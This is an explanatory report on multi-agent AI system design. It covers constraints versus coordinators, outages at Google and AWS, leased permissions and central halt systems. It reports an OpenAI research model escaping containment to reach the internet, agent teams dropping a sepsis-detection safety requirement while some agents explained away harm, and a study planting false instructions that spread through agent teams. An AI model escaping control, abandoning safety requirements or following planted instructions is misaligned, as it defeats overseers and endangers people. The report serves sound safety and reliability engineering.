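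### Requirements that belong to the whole team

Agents may also neglect a requirement because it isn't part of any agent's task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical requirements. Agents given a small part of the task tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole task.

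Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

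No program could meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging 73 costs $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which requirement the agents gave up.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An owner therefore can't predict how well a team will do on a task from the model's general ability or from the team's results on another task.

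Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody ran the complete program on real data. Some who noticed that it missed patients explained the problem away or left it to someone else. Accounting for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the average gap. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

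The researchers then tried several remedies. In the sepsis task, these were the average gains in the share of cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 |

The gain from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't eliminate the gap either.

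The project manager made one of the eight programmers the *safety lead*, which was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. The *safety specification* was a document that the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with everyone. The specification didn't make agents test the whole program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts. This would explain why the two remedies worked best together. The combination was also the most reliable on the news task, although it left an eight-point gap for Opus 4.6.

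The study covered only Claude models, and its results may not apply to requirements that a team can fully meet. But the remedies are easy to copy. In the earlier shop example, the search and product-page agents each removed safety notices, and customers missed a recall. The owner could publish the requirement that everyone who views a recalled product sees the warning. One agent could then visit the shop as a customer would, with permission to fix any page where the warning is missing. It would have authority over that one condition without having to tell the other agents what to do next.

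### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that combined central direction with constraints. Anthropic asked the agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the proof checker Lean could verify in every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. The agents completed the proof in 28.7 hours.

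| | What it included |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed in advance | 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, the definitions they use, 47 results already proved, the tools, and one lead with 999 helpers |
| Checked | Every command and file edit before it ran, every action again afterwards, and every submitted proof |
| Assigned by the lead | The parts of the problem and the helpers who worked on them |
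| Left open | How to prove each statement, and how to organise the work beyond the two roles |

Anthropic also gave the agents a one-sentence sketch of the usual route to the proof. Fixing the statements and definitions mattered because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the given statement. If the agents had been free to change the definitions, they could have proved an easier theorem under the same name.

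Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. It could connect only to a gateway to the model, the shared files and a shared database. A classifier examined each command and edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions later. When an agent submitted a proof to the shared files, a grader checked it.

With its own machine, each agent also had a fixed share of memory, disk space and processing power, so it could no longer use up what another agent needed. In earlier runs, about 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because one of these resources ran out.

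The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. Helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. But the lead didn't have to direct each step. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of the theorem, in September 2026, had used more structure. A researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, so the work moved to Prove2Me, a platform for building such proofs. The platform recorded which smaller statements each result depended on, and agents could query it for statements that were ready to work on. Anthropic says each statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse existing results. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, counts 29,500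 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code in the proof.

The 1,000 agents completed their proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They produced a third as much output while working as in the first effort, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they also had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 results from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much the looser organisation helped. Anthropic doesn't report a run without a lead, which would show how much the remaining central direction contributed.

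Anthropic could safely leave the method open because, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, Lean could reject a faulty proof no matter how the agents produced it. The shop can similarly check its backups by restoring each one on a spare machine and comparing it with the original data.

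## Avoiding a single point of failure while keeping the ability to stop the system

A gateway or runtime check can block bad actions, but every agent depends on it. An owner who removes the coordinator to make the shop more robust may therefore leave other single points of failure in place, and may also lose the one place from which they could stop every agent.

### What the shop gains without a coordinator

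A coordinator that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. During those hours, agents that need its commands are idle, while agents that store their constraints locally keep working.

Some services do better than 99.5%. In late November 2026, OpenAI's status page listed 99.97% uptime for its APIs and 99.55% for ChatGPT's Agent feature. Over a year, these rates would mean 2.6 hours of downtime for the APIs and 39 hours for Agent. But a coordinator can also fail because its machine crashes, its queue fills up or someone installs a faulty update.

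The timing of a coordinator outage matters as much as the total downtime. An hour without the coordinator might go unnoticed on a quiet night, but at the start of a sale the services would soon overload. If the coordinator and the agents use the same model service, removing the coordinator helps little when that service is down, because the agents can't make new decisions either.

The owner could also keep the coordinator and add a standby. If each is down 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for only 13 minutes a year. This is a serious alternative to removing the coordinator, but the standby needs a record of the orders the first coordinator already sent, or it may start the same nine servers again. Two copies of the same program may also crash on the same input.

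### Faults that reach every agent

Ten agents without a coordinator seem very unlikely to fail together. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. But suppose that a shared fault also takes down all ten for 0.1% of the time:

> P(all ten down) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 10<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.001

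The chance is now about one in a thousand, or almost nine hours a year. Practically all of that risk comes from *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Using a hundred agents or making each agent ten times as reliable wouldn't noticeably reduce the risk, but halving the chance of the shared fault would halve it.

The shop can also stop selling even when most of its agents are working. If customers need the basket, checkout and payments agents to buy anything, independent failures alone stop sales about 3% of the time. Each service should therefore be able to run for a while without its agent, on the servers it already has.

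The agents share at least four things, and each can go down or give wrong results.

| Shared part | If it goes down | If it is wrong | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store of constraints | Agents receive no new limits | Every agent follows the same faulty limit | Local copies and gradual releases |
| Model | No agent can make new decisions | Every agent makes the same mistake | Ordinary code for simple loops, and a different model for some agents |
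| Runtime check | It blocks every action or lets every action through | It makes the same error for all ten services | Separate copies, and a choice made in advance about what to allow |
| Network | Agents can't reach their tools or one another | Agents act on old readings | Local shares, and a safe default for missing readings |

A model service can be disrupted for hours. Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) records that on 10 June, Gemini models had elevated error rates for almost seven hours on the web, on phones and in Chrome.

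A shared mistake is harder to notice than an outage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *monoculture collapse*. In the paper's invented example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, with jobs such as monitoring transactions and scoring risks. All five are variants of one model that consistently misreads a certain pattern of wording. When fraudsters start using that pattern, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors find it.

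If five agents each missed 5% of new frauds independently, all five would miss the same one about once in three million cases. If they always missed the same ones, it would happen once in 20 cases. The real rate for copies of a model is probably between these figures but closer to the second, since copies often make the same choices.

Using several models helps less than it might seem to. Reid and colleagues point out that different models often have similar designs, training methods and training data. They suggest giving all the agents the same unfamiliar cases and measuring how similar their answers are. For example, if two models each miss 50 of 1,000 new frauds and their errors are independent, both should miss the same fraud in only about two or three cases. If both miss the same 40, the second model catches only ten of the 50 frauds that the first missed.

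### A faulty policy at Google Cloud

In June 2025, an error in one shared dataset disrupted Google Cloud around the world. The outage disrupted web checkout and payments at Ventrata, whose *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the incident.

The failure occurred in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own instance with its own policy database, but Google copies policy data between these databases almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

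On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region as a precaution, but the code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed. None did yet, so the gradual release never tested it. The code also couldn't handle missing data.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Within seconds, the policy reached the databases in every region. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

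Engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had included what it calls a "red button", a switch that turned off the new check. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central-1.

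The outage also took down Google's page for reporting outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Google (2025) recorded problems with Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other programs over about five hours.

Google ran a separate copy of Service Control in each region, but the fault still spread because all the copies read the same data. Google released its code gradually but not its policies, and a constraint is more like a policy than code. The shop's owner could make the same mistake by testing every new program on one agent but posting every new limit to all ten at once.

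### Competing updaters at Amazon Web Services

Redundant parts can also cause a failure by interfering with one another. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and databases, describes such a failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The disruption began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours.

It started with the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find DynamoDB's machines by looking up its name in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). A planning program regularly writes a new list of machines, and three updaters copy the lists into the directory. The updaters run in separate locations so that two can continue if one fails. Before applying a list, an updater checks once that the list is newer than the last one applied.

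That night, one updater was unusually slow. The table shows what happened, with invented numbers for the lists.

| Step | Event | List in the directory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Updater A checks that list 10 is newer than list 9, then falls behind | 9 |
| 2 | The planner writes lists 11 to 50 | 9 |
| 3 | Updater B applies list 50 and starts to delete very old lists | 50 |
| 4 | Updater A applies list 10, relying on its earlier check | 10 |
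| 5 | Updater B deletes list 10 because it is so old | None |

The deletion left the directory with no addresses for the database. It also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no updater could apply a later list, and people had to repair the records by hand. They found the source of the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m.

A fourth updater wouldn't have helped, because the fault, as on Deep Space 1, depended on unlikely timing between parts that were each working normally. Updater A relied on an out-of-date check, much like an agent that starts a long edit when the backup is 59 minutes old. An updater can avoid this by comparing the numbers and writing the list in a single step, and by never deleting the list in use.

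Customers' existing servers kept running throughout. But AWS manages its physical machines through leases, and it needs DynamoDB to renew them. As the leases lapsed, AWS could no longer start new servers on those machines. When DynamoDB recovered, the program that manages the machines tried to set up all their leases again. There were so many that its attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue.

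AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart some of the managing computers, which cleared their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28, more than three hours after the database was. A backlog of network settings then delayed new servers until 10:36.

Some protective mechanisms made the disruption worse. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty, and took working machines out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. A different safeguard failed on AWS's support site, which AWS had designed to bypass an account check if the check didn't respond. The check returned invalid responses instead, so the site blocked legitimate customers.

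### Changing a constraint safely

The two outages suggest a procedure for changing the shop's constraints:

1. **Number the new version and keep the old one.** An agent accepts a version only if its number is higher than that of the version it holds. To return to an earlier rule, the owner publishes it again under a new number.
2. **Validate it.** A program rejects blank fields and impossible values, and checks that the constraints still fit together. A test then triggers every new rule at least once, on a copy of the shop. Google's release skipped this step for its new quota check.
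3. **Release it in stages.** The recommendations agent might get the new version for an hour, then three more agents, then the rest. The owner should start with a service whose failure the shop can tolerate, but also one to which the new rule applies.
4. **Keep the last good version with each agent.** If the store goes offline or delivers a version with blanks, the agent continues under the copy it has. A version should count as good only after it has worked for a while, perhaps a full day.
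5. **Choose what happens when a check is down.** The owner has to decide this before the failure.

The order of the stages matters when a change moves resources from one agent to another. Suppose the owner raises the search agent's share from $100 to $150 an hour and cuts the recommendations agent's share from $100 to $50. If the search agent gets the new version first, the shares add up to $1,050 instead of $1,000. The recommendations agent should get it first and shut down its extra servers before the search agent starts more.

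Some changes can't happen in stages. For example, all ten services have to switch to a new format for product records at the same time, so the test on a copy of the shop matters more. A staged release can also miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

A local copy can go out of date. If the owner bans a dangerous action while the messages agent is offline, that agent still holds the old permission. The expiry date limits how long the agent can rely on that permission.

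When a check is down, it can *fail open*, which lets actions through, or *fail closed*, which blocks them. After its outage, Google decided that Service Control should fail open. Some customers may then exceed their quotas, but this does much less harm than rejecting everyone's requests. For the shop, the best choice depends on the action:

| Action | If the check is down | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
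| Answer a search | Allow | One bad answer does little harm |
| Start a server | Allow within the agent's local share | The share limits the cost |
| Change customer data | Block | The damage may be permanent |
| Stop payments after a break-in | Allow | Waiting could help the thief |

Failing open, which means allowing actions when a check fails, weakens security because an agent or intruder who can crash the check can then get past it. The program that calls the check should also treat a nonsensical answer as a failure. AWS's support site had a rule for when the check didn't respond, but none for when it gave a wrong answer.

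Finally, the agents shouldn't all retry at once when a failed part comes back. Google planned to use *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure.

### What someone can do from the centre

An owner who can change every agent's constraints can also break the shop with a single mistake. If the owner sets the joint limit to $100 instead of $1,000, the agents must cut from 90 servers to 10. An intruder could do worse by removing the ban on revealing card numbers. In both cases, the damage spreads faster when the agents obey promptly.

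An intruder who takes over a centre that issues only constraints gains somewhat less power than one who takes over a coordinator. They can't order the payments agent to send refunds to their own account, but they could loosen the rules until the agent would accept a fraudulent refund request.

The owner can protect some limits by building them into the tools, where the centre can't change them. For instance, the payment system might send refunds only to the card used for the original payment. Large changes could require two people, and the agents could carry them out slowly enough for someone to notice an error. AWS planned a similar limit on how much capacity its health checks could remove.

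Giving each person and program fewer permanent access rights also helps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI reduced these rights, known as *standing privileges*, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

Without any central control, nobody could stop the whole system at once. If the owner had to stop agents one by one, at one a minute, stopping the shop's ten agents would take ten minutes. Stopping a group of 10,000, like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, would take almost a week.

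Even stopping one agent can be difficult. If a reconciliation loop keeps the search agent's program running, it will restart the program each time someone shuts it down. The owner has to set the required number of copies to zero, so that the loop stops the agent instead of restarting it.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long a system can keep running when its automatic shutdown fails. An internal research model had reached the internet from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

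OpenAI detected the problem quickly but took two and a half hours to stop the run. Detecting and stopping an agent quickly both matter, because one that makes 30 requests a second can make about 270,000 in that time. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, notes that US lawmakers were then pushing for AI kill switches.

### Permissions that lapse by themselves

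A kill switch usually has to send a message, which may not arrive. If the agents' permission to act is instead a lease that lapses after ten minutes, as the leased spending shares did, the owner can stop the agents by not renewing it. This works even if the network is down or someone has destroyed the centre.

The drawback is that a long enough outage also stops the agents, because they can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a broken centre. If permissions last ten minutes and the centre fails for 45 minutes just after renewing them all, the agents work for ten minutes and then stand idle for 35. In general, with a permission of *L* minutes and a longer outage of *D* minutes, they are idle for *D* − *L* minutes.

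| Length of permission | Agents stop within | Idle during a 45-minute outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 44 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Not at all |

Agents that renew every five minutes may have only five left when the outage begins, and would then be idle for 40.

The owner can set a different time limit for each permission. The search agent's permission to start servers could last an hour, while the messages agent's permission to delete customer records could last a minute. In the same outage, search could keep adjusting to demand throughout, and only the deletions would have to wait. When a permission lapses, the service should also keep running on its existing servers, as AWS customers' servers did.

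An agent might keep acting after its permission expires because it is faulty or disobedient, or because its clock is wrong. The database and the company that rents out the servers should therefore check the permission themselves, using their own clocks, and refuse any request that lacks a valid permission.

Using several centres can make renewal more reliable, but it can also make the agents harder to stop. Suppose there are three centres, each down 0.5% of the time, and any one of them can renew a permission. All three are extremely unlikely to be down at once, but the owner has to reach all three to stop the agents. An intruder who controls one centre can keep the agents running.

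The owner could require renewals from two of the three instead. The agents then keep working if one centre fails, and the owner can stop them by withholding renewal from any two. With independent failures, the chance that at least two are down is:

> 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.000075

This is about 39 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for a single centre. An intruder with access to only one centre could neither stop the shop nor keep it running. The calculation again assumes that the centres share no faults, so they shouldn't all run the same untested update or depend on the same database.

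### OpenAI's central halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its wider safeguards, which include isolated training environments and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about that document, reports that training now takes place without an internet connection. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the job automatically.

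The halt system itself is the subject of OpenAI's *Control Room*. It tracks the jobs in which research models produce output, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they alert people or pause the job.
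2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of recent permissions, which in effect gives each job a very short lease. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate, but even with a 35-second delay, an agent that makes 30 requests a second could make only about 1,000 before it was stopped.

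Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses access to the model until Control Room is working again. An intruder therefore can't let a dangerous job run unchecked just by crashing Control Room.

The same design makes Control Room a single point of failure. If it were available only 99.5% of the time, research would stop for about 44 hours a year. This is easier to accept for research, which can usually wait, than for a shop in the middle of a sale. Anyone who gained control of Control Room could also halt all the jobs at once, or perhaps mark a dangerous one as permitted.

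A central stop also may not halt everything. Blocking a model's output prevents new decisions, but a program that an agent started earlier may keep running. In the shop, a bulk edit could continue to change customer records after the messages agent had stopped, so the owner would also have to withdraw the edit's access to the database. A central stop can't reach copies of an agent on someone else's computers.

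The case for a central halt is still strong. A shared fault can affect all the agents at once, and people may not have time to work out which ones are dangerous before stopping them. A central halt also doesn't require central command of the agents between emergencies.

The shop's owner can reduce the risks by keeping the halt system separate from the rest of the system. It should be able to withdraw permissions but not change constraints or issue commands, so that a thief who seizes it can close the shop but can't direct the agents. Any one of three trusted people might be able to stop the agents, while restarting them takes two. If the halt system fails, deletions and refunds could be suspended immediately while search keeps running for an hour. The owner also needs a way to stop the agents that uses different software, such as cancelling their accounts with the company that rents out the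 servers.

The failed shutdown in September is also a reason to practise shutdowns. Once a month, at four in the morning, the owner could stop all ten agents, time how long the last one takes to stop, and check that customers can still place orders. The agents should then restart a few at a time, so that they don't all request new permissions at once.

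## Testing the design against central command

The owner can test whether the shop sells more when its agents work within set limits than when a coordinator directs them by running both designs on a copy of the shop, with fake payments and recorded traffic from an earlier sale. The earlier calculations about queues and downtime answer only part of that question.

### A fair comparison

The obvious test sets a coordinator that issues orders against ten agents that follow posted limits. But these designs differ in two ways, because only one of them has a coordinator and only one of them uses orders. If the agents with limits sell more, the owner can't tell which difference was responsible. Four versions of the shop would separate the two:

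| Version | Who directs the agents during the sale | What the search agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Nobody, since one agent runs all ten services | Nothing |
| Orders | A coordinator | "Start nine servers" |
| Live limits | The same coordinator | "Answer 99% of searches within one second, using at most 18 servers" |
| Posted limits | Nobody | Limits of the same kind, posted before the sale |

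The coordinator sees the same figures and can send messages equally often whether it gives orders or sets live limits, so a difference in results between those two versions comes from the form its direction takes. Comparing live limits with posted ones shows the effect of having a coordinator at work during the sale. Comparing the teams with the single agent shows whether the shop needs a team.

Every version needs the same model, tools, information and runtime checks. If only the posted-limits version had a program that blocked overspending, the owner would be measuring the effect of that program. The versions also need the same total number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words by which companies usually charge for language models. With ten million tokens for the evening, ten agents under posted limits get a million each. A coordinator would use some of the same ten million, leaving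 less for the agents.

Unequal budgets can make a comparison hard to interpret. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which 45 of Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Nobody assigned them roles, but they shared clues on a forum, built tools and gradually specialised in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The two groups used different numbers of tokens and searched different amounts of code, so sharing clues may not account for the whole difference. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the agents that shared clues missed nine of the 21 found by those working separately.

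Lin (2026) avoids this problem in *Do More Agents Help?* by running single agents and teams on ten benchmarks with the same tools, answer format, and method of counting usage and logging each step. At most one of six team designs beat the single agent on average. The other five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower and offered worse value for money. All of them used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

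Teams aren't clearly worth the extra money with newer models either. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked on a coding benchmark alone and as a lead agent with helpers, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. An owner could also spend the extra money on letting one agent think for longer, so the single agent in the shop's test should get the full ten million tokens too.

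### What to measure and what to break

The owner needs at least four measurements from each run:

| Measure | In the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Success | The share of attempted orders that customers complete |
| Cost | Server rent, tokens and the time people spend helping |
| Violations | Every breach of a limit, counted by a program outside the agents |
| Recovery | Minutes until every service is back within its limits after a fault |

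These are better kept separate, because a combined score could hide the trade-off seen earlier in Anthropic's consulting and software tests, where teams were more effective but less ethical.

An evening without faults says little about recovery, so the owner also has to break something. At 18:05, in separate runs of each version, the owner could:

- stop the coordinator, or take the page of posted limits offline
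- stop the search agent
- give one agent a false figure, such as ten times the real number of searches
- put the same false figure into the coordinator's data, or into the posted limits

The last two tests may give opposite results for the same design, for reasons that the section on where errors start explains.

Published tests of this kind are rare, and some are easier to pass than they look. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) removed random agents from groups of 32, removed a "hub" agent, and swapped the model behind a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one round of work each time. But every agent was connected to every other, so the hub differed little from the other agents, and losing it probably did less harm than losing a coordinator would.

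The owner will need more runs than seems natural, because the same agents can behave differently on the same evening. Suppose a run counts as a success if every service stays within its limits all evening, and one design manages this in 80% of runs and another in 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the owner needs about:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196 runs of each design

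One bad decision at six o'clock affects every customer in a run, so thousands of customers in one run don't count as thousands of separate tests. Replaying the same evenings under every version removes some of the luck from the comparison. The owner can also start with a ten-minute rush instead of a whole evening, and test only the kinds of decision that the earlier sorting procedure left in doubt.

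### What a coordinator did for six kinds of task

Most published comparisons change who talks to whom. They don't change whether the direction comes as actions or as conditions. The largest careful one is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

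- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss their answers with one another over several rounds.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator splits up the task, checks the agents' results and combines them.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator does the same, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

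Kim and colleagues gave every design the same prompts and tools. They also matched the total budget, so an agent in a team had fewer steps available than an agent working alone.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | Decentralised, 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | Decentralised, 66.4% |
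| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | Independent, 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | One agent |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | One agent |

The coordinator's team had a success rate 80.8% higher than the single agent's at financial analysis. One agent could read the news and regulations, another could read the company's filings, and a third could work out the effects on its operations, all without waiting for each other. At the other extreme, independent agents succeeded at only 17.0% of the Minecraft tasks, a rate 70.0% lower than the single agent's.

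In Minecraft, the coordinator hurt the team's result by dividing up a task that one agent could do alone. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used up its budget on messages. With an unlimited budget it might have done better, but it would still have used more resources than a single agent to do the same thing.

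Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task. The rule fits the software and Minecraft results but not the office tasks, where discussion slightly raised a success rate that was already 62.9%. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its strictest check supported the finding that teams do well on tasks where a single agent does well, but not the finding that extra agents help less on those tasks, which the paper treats as only suggestive. The rule is a reason to measure a single agent's performance first, but that measurement isn't enough to decide whether to add more agents.

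On web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong agents beat teams with a strong coordinator and weak agents in all three companies' model families. If the shop can't afford the better model for every role, this is modest evidence for giving it to the agents.

None of this shows how constraints compare with commands. The centralised team's coordinator assigned parts of the task, but the agents still chose their own searches and tool calls. The independent team had nobody giving orders, but it had no shared limits or checks either, so it doesn't resemble a shop with posted limits and a program that blocks the 101st server.

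### How errors add up

*Error amplification* is the error rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent on the same work. Suppose a single agent running the whole shop makes a serious mistake on 5% of evenings. Ten agents now run one service each, and each of them also makes a serious mistake on 5% of evenings. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the evening, the amplification is:

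> (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) / 0.05 ≈ 8.0

Something goes wrong on 40% of evenings instead of 5%. Now add a coordinator that examines the agents' work and catches 80% of their mistakes, so that each agent has an uncaught mistake on only 1% of evenings:

> (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) / 0.05 ≈ 1.9

This assumes that the coordinator never makes mistakes of its own. If it spoils 5% of evenings by itself, the amplification rises to:

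> (1 − 0.95 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>) / 0.05 ≈ 2.8

The coordinator is still well worth having by this measure. It would have to spoil about a third of all evenings before the shop would be better off with no checking.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that running one service is as error-prone as running ten. If each agent made a serious mistake on only 0.5% of evenings because it had a tenth of the work, the amplification without checking would be about 1.0. The owner should therefore measure the agents' error rates instead of assuming that a team multiplies errors.

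The improvement from 8.0 to 1.9 also comes entirely from catching mistakes. A runtime check that caught the same 80% would achieve the same result without giving orders. The check can miss a mistake, but unlike a coordinator, it doesn't make plans that may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues report much larger figures, which other writers could easily mistake for ratios of this kind. They estimated from the text the agents produced how far failures spread through a team and caused extra work. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and a centralised team 4.4 times. The last column of the table divides the plain error rates, calculated from the average success rates in the paper:

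| Design | Average success | Turns per task | Amplification estimated from agents' text | Plain ratio of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

So independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The text-based measure also didn't help predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. The ranking still makes sense, since designs that included a check on the agents' work did better than the one without a check. Discussion among equals did at least as well as a coordinator on the final result.

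The coordinator was especially useful for catching omissions. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 8% in centralised teams. Hybrid teams had a problem of their own, with misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments in 12% of cases.

Discussion and coordination both take extra turns, though. The centralised team needed almost four times as many turns as the single agent. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to small teams predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. The shop's agents might need far fewer if they mostly work from posted limits and rarely talk, but the experiment didn't include such a team.

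### Where an error starts

A coordinator can also spread errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular programs for building agent teams. They planted a false but plausible notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six programs, the notice reached every agent, including in teams with reviewers.

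In two of the programs, a central agent directs the others. Xie and colleagues planted the notice once with the central agent and once with a worker:

| Program | Error starts at the centre | Error starts with a worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Reaches 100% of agents | Reaches 9.7% |
| CrewAI | Reaches 100% of agents | Reaches 15.9% |

This agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues. Their coordinators mostly dealt with workers' mistakes, which a central agent can filter because they have to pass through it to reach other agents. A mistake by the central agent itself goes unfiltered to all the other agents as an instruction.

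Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a simple model. If *k* of the agents whose messages an agent reads already believe the false claim, the chance that it adopts the claim in the next round is:

> 1 − (1 − β)<sup>*k*</sup>

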